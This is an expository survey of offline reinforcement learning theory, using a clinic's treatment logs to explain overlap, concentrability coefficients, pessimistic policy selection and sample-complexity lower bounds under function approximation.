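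Suppose a course of treatment has twenty visits, and the dose must rise at every one. States s₁ to s₂₀ represent these visits for a patient who has kept to the course so far. In each state, "raise" leads to the next state, and "hold" moves the patient permanently to a state z outside the course. Every reward is zero except the one for raising the dose in s₂₀, which may be good or bad. At every visit, the doctors toss a coin to choose between "raise" and "hold".

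The coin gives each action a probability of 1/2 in every state, which is the highest lower bound that strict overlap allows, and every state-action pair has positive probability in the log. Yet only one trajectory in 1,048,576 contains the pair that matters. In a log of a million trajectories, there is a 39 per cent chance that no patient completed the course.

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of chain into a general lower bound. Take S states, A actions, a horizon of H steps and mean rewards between −1 and 1, and fix the logging policy in advance, without knowledge of the decision process. For 0 < ε < 1/2 and a small δ, suppose an algorithm returns a policy within ε of optimal with probability above 1 − δ on every such process. It then needs at least a constant times

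A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ)/ε²

trajectories. The bound holds even if every transition is deterministic.

In every state, any logging policy must choose at least one of the A actions with probability 1/A or less, and the proof makes that action the one that leads forward in the chain. A logged trajectory therefore reaches the final rewarded pair with probability at most A^(−H). The proof then compares two copies of the chain that differ only in the mean of the final reward, which is 2ε in one and −2ε in the other, with normal noise of variance 1. A policy within ε of optimal must complete the chain more than half the time in the first copy and less than half the time in the second. No policy does both, so the algorithm must distinguish the copies, and it can do so only from completed trajectories.

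With m trajectories, the relative entropy (a statistical distance) between the two logs is at most 8mε²/A^H. A standard inequality then implies that the algorithm fails on at least one copy with probability at least ¼ · exp(−8mε²/A^H). To keep the failure probability below δ, the algorithm needs more than A^H · ln(1/(4δ))/(8ε²) trajectories. For the twenty-visit course, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 21 million trajectories. The exponent in the theorem contains S − 1 as well as H because the chain needs a new state for each step.

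No logging policy chosen in advance can do better than coin tossing against this construction. If the doctors raised the dose only one time in ten, 2²⁰ would become 10²⁰. Starting from good doctors doesn't help either, because Xiao and colleagues prove essentially the same bound when the logging policy is already within 2ε of optimal and the aim is only to get within ε. In the chain, doctors who almost never finish the course lose at most 2ε, and their records still don't show whether finishing it would help.

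Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Yin and co-authors that about H³/(d_m ε²) trajectories are enough for offline learning, where d_m is the smallest probability with which the log visits any state-action pair at a given step. This does not make offline learning easy in our chain, where d_m is about one in a million. The bound is polynomial in 1/d_m, but 1/d_m can grow exponentially with the length of treatment.

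The number of records needed is polynomial if someone can design the distribution over pairs directly. The chain has 21 states and two actions, so there are 42 pairs. If each record starts from a pair drawn uniformly, about 238 of 10,000 single-step records will start from the decisive pair. For problems that discount future rewards by a factor γ per step, about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) such records are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order.

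This kind of data usually requires a simulator. The clinic can't place a new patient in s₂₀ without the nineteen visits that lead there. Even with a simulator, as Che points out, the amount of data needed to cover all pairs uniformly grows with the number of states, which is enormous in a game like Go. Learners who can adjust their choices as results come in also avoid the exponential data requirement, for instance by deliberately continuing treatment for the few patients who have got far along the course. The director can't do this because she has only the finished log. Later sections discuss how much easier her task becomes if the log has to cover only one good policy, and the lower bounds that arise from generalising across states.

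### Checking a real log

A common summary of how much a log can support is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

If every patient's recovery is equally noisy, this is roughly the number of unweighted records that would give the same precision. For treatment C, it equals the number of patients who received C, about ten. For the guideline "A for younger patients, B for the elderly", the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 4,800, so the 1,000 records are equivalent to about 208 unweighted ones. This figure can hide how little data there is on some patients, since only forty elderly patients in the log received B.

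Other checks compare contexts directly. With one or two measurements, a scatterplot of the patients on each treatment is often enough. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of deaths from severe sepsis, describes a formal test of whether each treated patient lies within the range spanned by the untreated ones, and the reverse. It warns that patients rarely pass this test when there are many measurements. For sequential problems, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating density ratios or leverage scores (which measure how unusual a case is, given the features in the log) and setting a threshold before anyone uses the learned policy. If the log fails this check, Steier advises reporting an interval for the policy's value and waiting for more data.

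These checks are better at detecting poor overlap than at confirming good overlap. If a classifier predicts the doctors' choices well, overlap is poor, but if it predicts them badly, it may just be a bad classifier.

The effective sample size can even improve when the director discovers a gap. None of the patients over eighty received B. Once she treats them as a separate context, the largest weights fall from 10 to 8.75 and the effective sample size rises from 208 to 234. The gap does show in the average weight, which is 0.95, so she should check both numbers.

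Very rare treatments can also go unnoticed. Suppose the doctors give B to one patient in 10,000, and a new policy would give it to a random 5 per cent. In a log of 1,000 patients, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody received B. Every weight is then about 0.95 and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, although the true variance of the weights implies about 39. The average weight is again a warning sign because it is below its expected value of 1, but it would be about the same if the doctors never gave B.

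The director calculates all these diagnostics from recorded contexts and treatments alone, so none of them can detect hidden confounding.

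## Covering one good policy instead of every action

The director may not need a good estimate for every treatment. If she only wants a guideline that works well, it could be enough for the log to include many patients whose doctors did what a good guideline would recommend. Having little data on a bad treatment is harmful only if it leads her to choose that treatment by mistake.

Theorists measure this kind of coverage with concentrability coefficients. Let μ(s, a) be the logged distribution, meaning the share of records with state s and action a. The single-policy concentrability coefficient of a policy π is the smallest number C^π such that

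d^π(s, a) ≤ C^π · μ(s, a)  for every state s and action a.

If C^π = 1, the log has the distribution that π would produce. If C^π = 10, some pair is ten times as common under π as in the log. The coefficient is infinite if π reaches a pair that the log lacks. The uniform coefficient is the largest C^π over all policies, and C* is the coefficient of an optimal policy.

*Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* (Miyaguchi, 2024) traces the uniform coverage assumption to Munos (2003) and to Munos and Szepesvári (2008), who used it to analyse algorithms that approximate value and policy iteration. Liu and colleagues showed in 2020 that a cautious learner needs only the single-policy version.

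If each patient visits once and the mix of future patients matches the log, C^π is the largest inverse-probability weight. For the guideline "A for younger patients, B for the elderly" it is 10, because the doctors gave B to one elderly patient in ten. The uniform coefficient is also 10, because no treatment is rarer in either group. The doctors seldom chose the best treatment for the elderly, so the director of this clinic gains nothing by asking for coverage of only one policy. The two coefficients differ most when the doctors usually choose well.

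With several visits, the coefficient compares how often pairs occur, regardless of their order. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe a process with one state and two actions, where a coin toss chooses each logged action. Each pair makes up half the records, so every policy has a coefficient of at most 2, however long the process runs. By contrast, the importance weight of a fixed sequence of twenty actions is 2²⁰.

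When actions change the state, the coefficient can grow just as fast. In the course of treatment where the dose must rise at all twenty visits, "always raise" has a coefficient of about a million if the doctors decide each dose by coin toss. If they instead raise the dose at 95 per cent of visits, 36 per cent of patients receive all twenty increases and the coefficient is 2.8. The exponential lower bound of Xiao and colleagues does not apply to doctors who know the illness this well.

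### How a rare treatment wins by luck

Suppose 1,000 patients share one context and doctors choose between two treatments, A and B. They give A with probability 0.999, and every patient on A scores 50. They give B with probability 0.001. A quarter of patients on B score 100 and the rest score 0, so B averages 25. The best policy is to always give A, with C* = 1/0.999, or about 1.001. The uniform coefficient is 1/0.001 = 1,000, because "always give B" is one of the policies.

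Positivity holds here, and the log covers the best policy almost perfectly. But if the only patient who received B recovered fully, a greedy rule, which picks the treatment with the highest average, would pick B (100 against 50), and the clinic would lose 25 points per patient.

B beats A in about 11 per cent of such logs. If there are twenty treatments like B, each with probability 0.001, at least one beats A in about 91 per cent of logs, although A still makes up 98 per cent of the records. A longer log would help this clinic, but another clinic could always have rarer treatments. Rashidinejad and colleagues use essentially this example and prove that for every log size of 500 or more records, there is a bandit in which the best action makes up at least 91 per cent of the log and the greedy rule still loses nearly 0.3 of the reward range on average.

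### Choosing by the lower bound

Pessimism means subtracting from each average a penalty that reflects how uncertain the average is, and then picking the treatment with the best result. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty

b(a) = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where K is the number of treatments and N(a) is the number of patients who received a. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, all K averages are then within their penalties of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ.

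In our log, with δ = 0.001, the penalty is 6.4 points for A (999 patients) and 204 points for B (one patient). The lower bounds are 43.6 for A and −104 for B, so the rule picks A. With 1,000 records, the rule would pick B only if at least thirteen patients had received B and done almost perfectly. The chance that thirteen patients on B all recover fully is about one in 67 million.

The guarantee takes one line to prove. Write r̂(a) for the average in the log, r̄(a) for the true mean, and â for the treatment the rule picks. If every average is within its penalty of the truth, then for any treatment a,

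r̄(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r̄(a) − 2b(a).

The middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. The chosen treatment is therefore at most 2b(a) worse than a, regardless of the penalties on the other treatments. It is at most 12.9 points worse than A. For the greedy rule, the same reasoning gives r̄(â) ≥ r̄(a) − b(a) − b(â). The last term is the error in the average of the treatment the rule picks, which is 204 points if it picks B.

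Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) prove the same inequality for whole policies in *Policy learning "without" overlap*. A greedy learner may pick a policy because of an error in that policy's estimate, so it needs accurate estimates for every candidate. A pessimistic learner needs valid penalties for every candidate, but they need only be small for the policy it is meant to match.

The covered policy need not be the best one. Suppose B is really worth 90. The best policy now has a coefficient of 1,000, and the rule still picks A in nearly every log and loses 40 points. Its guarantee about A still holds, though, and one patient provides little information about B.

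The penalty must also be reasonably tight. In the clinic's table, 360 elderly patients received A, with a mean score of 40, and 40 received B, with a mean of 55. With δ = 0.05 and four cells in the table, the lower bounds are 40 − 8.4 = 31.6 for A and 55 − 25.2 = 29.8 for B. The rule therefore keeps the elderly on A, although B is 15 points better. These penalties are large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. If the director uses the observed standard deviation of 20 instead, the penalties shrink to about 2.6 and 7.9 points, and the rule picks B.

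Penalties of this kind do not account for hidden confounding, which can bias an average no matter how many patients it includes. A later section considers pessimism about confounding too.

### How much data this takes

Rashidinejad and colleagues assume N independent records from μ, with rewards between 0 and 1, and measure the average loss compared with an optimal policy. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. S is the number of contexts or states, and γ is the discount factor.

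| Setting | Loss of the pessimistic rule, at most | Worst-case loss of any rule, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One context | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) if C* ≥ 2; exponentially small in N if C* < 2 |
| Two or more contexts | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N |
| Markov decision process | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

None of these bounds contains the uniform coefficient. The rule is also the same for every value of C*, so it can be applied without knowing C*.

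When C* is below 2 and there is only one context, more than half the patients received the best treatment. The director can then ignore the recovery scores and imitate the doctors by picking the most common treatment. If the best treatment has a probability of 0.8, the chance that it is not the most common among 100 patients is less than one in a billion. Pessimism does worse because it still relies partly on noisy averages. Its penalty can be raised to bring it closer to imitation or lowered to bring it closer to the greedy rule, but Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting is optimal at both C* = 1.5 and C* = 6.

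Imitation stops working once there are several contexts, because the doctors can be right about most patients and consistently wrong about one group. At our clinic, copying the most common treatment would give A to all the elderly and lose 6 points on average, however many records we had. The pessimistic rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every value of C*. For 100 contexts and 10,000 records, the formula gives a loss of about 0.11 of the reward range at C* = 2, 0.02 at C* = 1.01 and 0.01 at C* = 1. The rule does as well as imitation on an expert's log, and its loss grows smoothly as the log gets worse.

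The factor C* − 1 comes from a simple count. The log must contain each context with its best treatment at a rate of at least p(x)/C*. Best treatments therefore make up at least 1/C* of the log, and all other treatments make up at most 1 − 1/C*, which is no more than C* − 1. If C* is close to 1, few patients have contexts in which the doctors often chose another treatment. In the remaining contexts, the best treatment has so many more records than the others that the penalties alone are enough to select it. The term S/N covers rare contexts where the best treatment happens never to appear in the log.

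For a Markov decision process, the algorithm works out the value of each state-action pair as usual but subtracts a penalty at every pair in every round. Its loss compared with π is then at most about twice the penalties that π itself would collect along its path. We can see how C* enters. The penalty at a state s under the optimal policy is roughly 1/√(N · μ(s, π*(s))), which is at most √(C*/(N · d*(s))), where d*(s) is the share of time the optimal policy spends in s. Weighting by d*(s) and summing over states gives

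Σ_s d*(s) · √(C*/(N · d*(s))) = √(C*/N) · Σ_s √d*(s) ≤ √(SC*/N).

The powers of 1 − γ come from the size of the values and from adding up penalties over time. The upper and lower bounds on the number of records differed by a factor of (1 − γ)⁻².

Later work closed the corresponding gap for processes with a fixed horizon H. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, prove a bound on the loss of order √(H³SC*/n) from n trajectories, which matches the lower bound. The earlier algorithm's bound has H⁵ in place of H³, so for a course of twenty visits, the newer bound gives the same guarantee with 1/400 as many patients.

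*Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to a learner that updates values without first estimating transition probabilities. The learner's loss is of order √(H⁶SC*/T), where T = nH is the total number of steps in the log. The number of available actions affects the loss only through C* and a logarithmic factor. If the doctors choose almost optimally, a clinic with a hundred treatments therefore needs hardly more data than one with two.

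*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a "clipped" version of C* that caps d*(s, a) at 1/S, so the log can contain less data on states that the best policy visits very often. The clipped coefficient is at most C* and can be as low as 1/S. With it, the optimal rate holds at every level of accuracy, with no minimum log size.

All these bounds grow with S, which is no use if every patient is unique. The next section deals with learners that generalise across states and measure coverage through features or Bellman errors. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem in contextual bandits by limiting the policies instead. Their learner compares policies from a fixed class, such as small decision trees, using weighted averages with a penalty for each policy. Suppose the doctors give the best policy's treatment with probability at least η* in every context.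 With N records and K treatments, the loss is then of order

√( D · ln(NK²) / (η*N) ),

where D measures how rich the class of policies is. An earlier guarantee for greedy learners, by Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), has the same form but needs the floor η under every treatment in every context. Jin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so overlap for the best policy determines the difficulty of the problem.

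The results extend to logs from algorithms that adjust their choices as they learn. Such algorithms gradually stop trying treatments that seem bad, which removes overlap for those treatments but leaves plenty for the good ones.

The method needs the exact logging probabilities, which our clinic doesn't have. Even if the director knew them, the theorem's penalty would be too large to rule any policy in or out. It is a basic error measure, 6.9 points for our guideline, multiplied by about 67, which comes to over 400 points on a 100-point scale. In practice, Jin and colleagues set the multiplier by cross-validation, and pessimism improved the learned policies in their tests on simulations and 33 real datasets.

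### What the director can do without positivity

An analyst can find a good policy without positivity for every context-action pair. Suppose the doctors never gave treatment B to anyone over eighty. A pessimistic method assigns B the worst possible value for those patients, so they stay on treatment A. The resulting guideline is close to the best one that uses only treatments logged for each kind of patient, provided those treatments have enough records. The analyst needs positivity for every pair only if she wants to evaluate every policy.

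She also cannot confirm that the guideline she found is close to the best one. In the log with one patient on B, the lower bound for A is 43.6 and B could be worth anything up to 100, so B could be as much as 56 points better. The theorem guarantees a small loss if C* is small, but she cannot tell whether it is small without knowing which treatment is best, which is what she was trying to find out.

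I think this is the most serious weakness of single-policy coverage. It matters less for the method, which runs without C* and has a guarantee that applies to every comparison policy at once. With one visit per patient, the director can take any guideline, compute its coefficient from the logging probabilities, and bound how much worse her chosen guideline could be, but she can't do this for the best guideline without knowing which one it is.

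Even this becomes difficult with several visits, because a policy's occupancy depends on transition probabilities that she may know only for the pairs in the log. Miyaguchi points out that she often cannot tell from the data whether a policy will reach a given state.

### When no good policy has coverage

The coefficient of the best policy may also be infinite. Miyaguchi lists several ordinary causes, including censored data, a change in which patients arrive, and unrecorded restrictions on the doctors' choices. Records that stop after ten visits cannot cover a twelve-visit course of treatment if patients respond differently at later visits.

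The loss may be small if the best policy relies on only a few missing pairs. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that the ratio condition can fail on pairs that the policy reaches with total probability ξ, if we accept an extra loss that depends on ξ. Giving B to all the elderly has an infinite coefficient when no one over eighty received it. If we set aside the over-eighties, who are 5 per cent of patients, the coefficient is 8.75 and the extra loss is at most 5 points. More data does not remove this loss. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives a bound for arbitrary logs, in which a constant gap remains for the rewards that the best policy earns outside the log's coverage.

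Miyaguchi instead judges a policy by its worst-case value, which is its lowest value across all environments that would generate the same distribution of logs. Miyaguchi proves that this equals the policy's value in a truncated environment, where any pair missing from the log earns nothing and sends the patient to a state that earns nothing forever. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so zero is the lowest possible reward. Policies that use only logged pairs keep their true values, and the values of all other policies may be understated but never overstated.

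Of our clinic's two earlier guidelines, keeping the over-eighties on A is better under this criterion. It scores 62.75, compared with 61.25 for "B for all the elderly."

With finitely many states and actions, every policy has a finite coefficient in the truncated environment. The number of records needed to get within ε of the best worst-case value grows as 1/ε², provided the learner's function classes can represent the solution. In earlier work by Zhan and colleagues (2022), which made similarly weak modelling assumptions but assumed single-policy coverage, the number grew as 1/ε⁶. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data instead of 64 times as much. If some optimal policy has coverage, a nearly optimal solution to the worst-case problem is also nearly optimal in the usual sense.

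This is a good answer to the complaint that the theory is uninformative when C* is infinite. But it doesn't help a director who suspects that the doctors have been avoiding the best treatment. A finite coefficient can also be enormous, as it was for the twenty-visit course.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether the learner should plan for the worst case. Their learner starts with a probability distribution over models of the environment, updates it with the log, and looks for the policy with the highest average value across the models. To measure coverage, they divide each model's squared error on the pairs that π would visit by its squared error on the pairs in the log. A robust coefficient takes the largest ratio over all plausible models. It is infinite if some model fits the logged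 pairs perfectly but is wrong about an unlogged pair that π uses. The Bayesian coefficient averages each error over the models before dividing. It never exceeds the largest ratio among those models, and it can be finite when that ratio is infinite.

Even when coverage is finite in this sense, more data may not solve the problem. As the log grows, the average error on logged pairs shrinks towards zero, but beliefs about a treatment nobody received do not change unless the prior links it to others. Without such a link, the Bayesian coefficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of records. The guarantee of Ni and colleagues depends on the square root of the ratio of the coefficient to the number of records, so it stops improving. It also requires coverage of both the best policy and the policy the learner chooses, whereas pessimism requires coverage of only the best policy.

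The Bayesian learner gains the ability to adapt once its policy is in use. Ni and colleagues test this on a bandit with two arms and 100 rounds, where the log contains only an arm that gives a reward half the time. A learner with a heavy penalty never leaves that arm. The Bayesian learner briefly tries the other arm and keeps whichever does better, so it loses a little reward if the new arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better. On 33 benchmark datasets, their full algorithm roughly matched the leading pessimistic ones. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality logs and with medium-quality logs of moderate coverage. At the clinic, a policy of this kind would experiment by trying B on patients whom the doctors had never given it, which the director had hoped to avoid.

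## Coverage when the learner must generalise across states

The bounds in the previous section grow with S, the number of states, so they help little when few states occur more than once in the log. The director then has to assume that patients with different records have related expected outcomes, an approach theorists call function approximation.

The assumption usually concerns the action value Q^π(s, a), the expected total reward from giving treatment a in state s and following guideline π from then on. Q* is the action value of an optimal guideline. The director picks a class F of candidate functions, such as all linear functions of thirty measurements, and uses the log to choose among them. In ordinary regression, the number of records needed depends on how rich F is and does not grow with the number of different patients. Richness is the number of coefficients d for linear functions,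 or the logarithm of the number of functions if F is finite. The director hopes the same holds for action values, which add up rewards over many visits.

The least the director can assume is realizability, meaning that the true value function belongs to F. That function is Q^π if she wants to evaluate π, and Q* if she wants the best guideline.

Bellman completeness asks for more. Most methods work backwards from the last visit, as the director did when there were few states, but they fit a function from F at each visit instead of averaging within cells. If f is the estimate for the later visit, the target of the next fit is

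(Tf)(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + E[max_{a′} f(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state. (For evaluation, the guideline's own choice of action replaces the maximum.) F is Bellman complete if Tf belongs to F for every f in F. Every fit then has its target inside the class, even when the later estimate is wrong. Realizability guarantees this only when the later estimate is exactly right. Completeness is awkward to arrange, because a richer class can lose it. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a single function to F can be enough.

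For linear functions, coverage can be defined in terms of features. Suppose a vector φ(s, a) of d features, with length at most 1, describes each state and treatment. Feature coverage means that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[φφᵀ], averaged over the log, is not too close to zero. This eigenvalue measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least, and it is at most 1/d. If each patient has one visit and the reward is linear in φ, feature coverage is enough for ordinary least squares to predict every treatment's result accurately, including treatments the doctors never gave to that kind of patient.

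### Linear values at exponential cost

This does not carry over to many visits. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that the value of every policy is linear in known features and that the smallest eigenvalue is 1/d, the largest possible value. They prove that estimating the value of any policy to within a constant can still take on the order of (d/2)^H records, where H is the number of visits.

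With eight features and twenty visits, the construction has only 100 states, four ordinary and one special at each visit. Treatment a₁ sends every patient to the special state of the next visit, and a₂ leaves patients in their current state. Ordinary states give no reward until the last visit, when the reward is +1 or −1 with mean r₀. New patients start in the special state, but the log contains only ordinary states, with both treatments appearing equally often in each.

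Each of the eight ordinary state-treatment pairs has its own feature, so the log has perfect feature coverage. The special state's feature vector is half the sum of the four vectors for a₁. Its value is therefore half the sum of four equal values, which is twice the value of giving a₁ in an ordinary state. Unlogged rewards in the special states make this true at every visit, so the value doubles with each step back from the end and reaches 2²⁰ · r₀ at the first visit.

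A new patient's prospects are worth 0 if r₀ = 0 and 1 if r₀ = 2⁻²⁰. To tell these cases apart, the director has to detect a bias of about one in a million in the final rewards, which takes on the order of 2⁴⁰ records, or about a trillion. Unlimited data would settle the question, because linearity determines the values of states missing from the log, but extrapolating to those states doubles the error at every visit.

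Completeness would prevent the doubling, but it fails here. Suppose the estimate for the next special state is wrong by e. All four ordinary states lead there under a₁, so their estimates are also wrong by e, and half their sum is wrong by 2e. An exact one-step update for the current special state would be wrong by only e, because it adds a fixed reward to the next state's value. The two agree only when e = 0, so a linear function can represent the true values but not the update of a slightly wrong value.

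The result also applies to finding a good policy. If the first decision is between a guaranteed 0.5 and entering this process, the director has to know the process's value to choose well.

Wang, Foster and Kakade give two conditions under which a guideline can be evaluated from the log. The first is feature coverage together with completeness for the guideline, in which case a polynomial number of records is enough. The second is that the features patients show one step later under the guideline resemble those in the log. They measure the mismatch at each visit h by a factor C_h of at least 1, and their bound on the squared error contains the product of these factors. Over twenty visits, a factor of 1.1 at each visit gives a product of about 6.7, and a factor of 2 gives about a million.

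In processes that never end, feature coverage may not be enough to identify the best policy, even with infinitely many records. Foster and colleagues cite a two-state example of this by Amortila and co-authors.

### When the log covers too much

In the construction above, patients spend all their time in states that don't appear in the log, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. Uniform concentrability rules out this construction by requiring that no policy reaches any pair much more often than the log does. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that this is still not enough if the only assumption about F is realizability, and Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture.

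Their construction fits the clinic if we shorten treatment to three visits. A new patient can receive drug A, which the director knows is worth 37.5 points, or drug B. After B, the patient shows one of very many blood profiles, and at the last visit has either recovered (100 points) or not (0 points). The log also includes patients with blood profiles that B never produces. These patients either fail to recover or end up on maintenance therapy, for which the log has no scores. Two accounts of the illness are possible.

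| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profiles that B can produce | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of recovery from such a profile | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of maintenance from any other profile | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Score on maintenance | 33⅓ | 100 |
| Value of drug B | 25 | 50 |
| Logged profiles followed by recovery | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged profiles followed by maintenance | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Logged profiles followed by no recovery | 1/2 | 1/2 |

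The outcome frequencies are the same under both accounts, but drug A is better under the first and drug B under the second, and choosing the wrong drug loses 12.5 points. The score on maintenance would show which account is correct. Concentrability still holds if the log omits that score, because no treatment brings a new patient to maintenance. The log contains every pair that a policy can reach, with a concentrability coefficient of at most 16.

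The value functions also do not distinguish the profiles that B produces from the others. Within each account, every profile has the same value, since 3/4 × 33⅓ = 25 and 1/2 × 100 = 50, so a class of two functions, one per account, contains the value function of every policy.

The director could look for those profiles in the log. Some records show which profile followed drug B, and others show what happened after a given profile, so she can combine them only if the same profile appears in both. Suppose there are a billion profiles and 10,000 unlinked records, of which one in sixteen shows a patient receiving B and half start from a profile. The chance that any profile appears twice is less than 2 per cent.

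Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least a constant times S^(1/3) records to avoid a constant loss. S can grow without limit while F and the concentrability coefficient stay the same, so no bound on the number of records needed can depend only on F, concentrability and the horizon.

This mechanism is called over-coverage. If the log held only profiles that B can produce, the recovery rate among them would be either a quarter or a half, and a few dozen records would be enough to tell which. The records of other profiles obscure this rate, and the director can't discard them because she can't tell which they are. Giving B to a few dozen new patients would also answer the question, so the gap between learning offline and learning by trial can be arbitrarily large.

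No real clinic has records of patients whom no course of treatment could produce, so Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for logs that come from a mixture of policies. They replace maintenance with another layer of profiles of the same kind, and repeat this many times. Every state is now reachable, but the chance of reaching the revealing final score halves with each layer, so a log of reasonable size will almost never include it. The number of records must then be either polynomial in the number of states (up to logarithms) or exponential in the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon.

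### Linked records

Linking each patient's visits would solve the three-visit example, because the director could follow patients from drug B to their outcomes and ignore the other patients. Foster and colleagues left open whether linked trajectories help in general. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that linked trajectories do not help with evaluating a policy in the worst case.

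Their explanation starts with states that every function in F treats alike. If such states also never repeat in the log, the director has no means of telling them apart, and the best she can do is to lump them together. She then estimates how a group of patients moves from visit to visit, with each state in the group weighted by its frequency in the log. The aggregated concentrability coefficient compares these lumped movements with the log. It is the largest ratio between a group's share of patients under the lumped model of the guideline and the share of records with that group on the guideline's treatment. (The definition ignores groups that matter less than the accuracy ε.)

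The lumped coefficient can be far larger than the ordinary one. In one example, an illness has three stages and each patient makes twenty visits. Half the patients start at stage 3, 47.5 per cent at stage 1 and 2.5 per cent at stage 2. The guideline's treatment moves patients from stage 1 to stage 2 and from stage 2 to stage 3, where they stay. The doctors give this treatment at only one in 400 visits. Under their usual treatment, half the patients at stages 1 and 2 move to stage 3 at each visit and the rest stay where they are.

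Under the guideline, every patient is at stage 3 by the third visit, and stage 3 always makes up at least half the log. The ordinary coefficient is of order H³. The treatment's rarity contributes a factor of H², and the small number of stage-2 patients at the second visit contributes the remaining factor of H.

Now suppose F does not distinguish stages 1 and 2. Most early-stage patients in the log are at stage 1, and the guideline's treatment moves them to stage 2, which is still early. In the lumped data, early patients therefore seem to have at least a 19/22 chance of staying early at each visit. The lumped model predicts that more than 2 per cent of patients will be in the early group at visit 20, although nobody would be there under the guideline. In the log, only about one patient in a million is in that group by then. In general, the aggregated coefficient grows exponentially with H,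 and Jia and colleagues prove that the number of unlinked records needed grows in proportion to that coefficient.

If each patient's visits were linked, the director could look at patients who happened to receive the guideline's treatment twice in a row and see where they ended up. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues insert many extra steps between visits. At each extra step, one action leaves the patient's state unchanged and the other replaces it with a random draw from the log's distribution for that visit. The behaviour policy chooses between them with equal probability. After twenty extra steps, the chance that no replacement has occurred is about one in a million, so the longer trajectory gives the director almost no more information than unlinked records would. The guideline always leaves the state unchanged at these steps, so it keeps its value, and its concentrability coefficient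 at most doubles.

The theorem concerns evaluation and needs only one policy's value to be in F. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) shows that linked records help when the director assumes more and wants a good policy. If every policy's value is linear in d known features and uniform concentrability holds, a number of trajectories polynomial in d, H and the concentrability coefficient, divided by ε², is enough to find a policy within ε of optimal. This number does not depend on the size of the state space. Unlinked records are not enough under the same assumptions, because the two value functions in Foster and colleagues' example can serve as two linear features. Tkachuk and Weisz's method approximates the process by a simpler one that skips certain states, and estimating what happens across a skipped stretch is easy only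 if the records on either side belong to the same patient.

### Conditions that are enough

With unlinked records, the underlying difficulty is that the director cannot easily check a candidate value function. The obvious test compares f(s, a) with r + max f(s′) in each record and averages the squared differences. For unlimited data this average equals

E[(f − Tf)²] + E[Var(r + max f(s′) | s, a)].

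The first term is the Bellman error, which is zero for Q*. The second is randomness in what happens next. Its size differs between candidate functions, so a wrong function can have the lowest total. We could separate the terms with two independent outcomes from the same state, but states do not repeat. The second term disappears if the state and treatment fully determine what happens next. Foster and colleagues note that realizability and concentrability are then sufficient.

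Completeness gives the director another way to estimate the Bellman error of f, which is to also search F for the function g that best predicts r + max f(s′). Because Tf is in F, the best g has only the error caused by randomness, and subtracting its average squared error from that of f leaves the Bellman error. Chen and Jiang showed that under uniform concentrability, realizability and completeness, the director needs only polynomially many records.

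Completeness can require a very large F, as the blood-profile example shows. Updating the first account's values with the second account's transitions gives 50 for profiles that B produces and 16⅔ for all others. The director doesn't know which profiles B produces, so F would need a function for every possible way of dividing the profiles into these two groups. Even the logarithm of the number of functions is then proportional to the number of profiles.

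Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, keep the weak assumption about F and strengthen coverage. They require every treatment to have a probability of at least 1/C_A in every state, and they require

P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C_S · μ(s′)

for every state s, treatment a and next state s′, where μ(s′) is the share of s′ in the log. Later authors call this pushforward concentrability. It applies even to states that no policy reaches from the start, so the log in the drug example would have to include patients on maintenance, and their scores would decide between the two accounts.

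The algorithm compares candidate functions in pairs, as in a tournament. For two candidates f and f′, it groups state-treatment pairs so that both functions are roughly constant within each group. This takes only on the order of 1/ε² groups, whereas grouping by all candidates at once could take exponentially many. The algorithm then averages r + max f(s′) within each group, which removes the randomness, and measures how far f is from these averages. It repeats this for each f against every other candidate and keeps the one whose largest distance is smallest. This works because Q* has a small distance in every comparison, while a bad function has a large distance when paired with Q*.

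With C = C_S · C_A, the number of records required is of order C² ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸), where γ is the discount factor and ε is expressed as a fraction of the largest possible value. For γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁸ alone is 100 million. The tournament must also compare every pair of functions, which is infeasible for a large class. It is more practical for choosing among, say, ten value functions that different algorithms have already produced.

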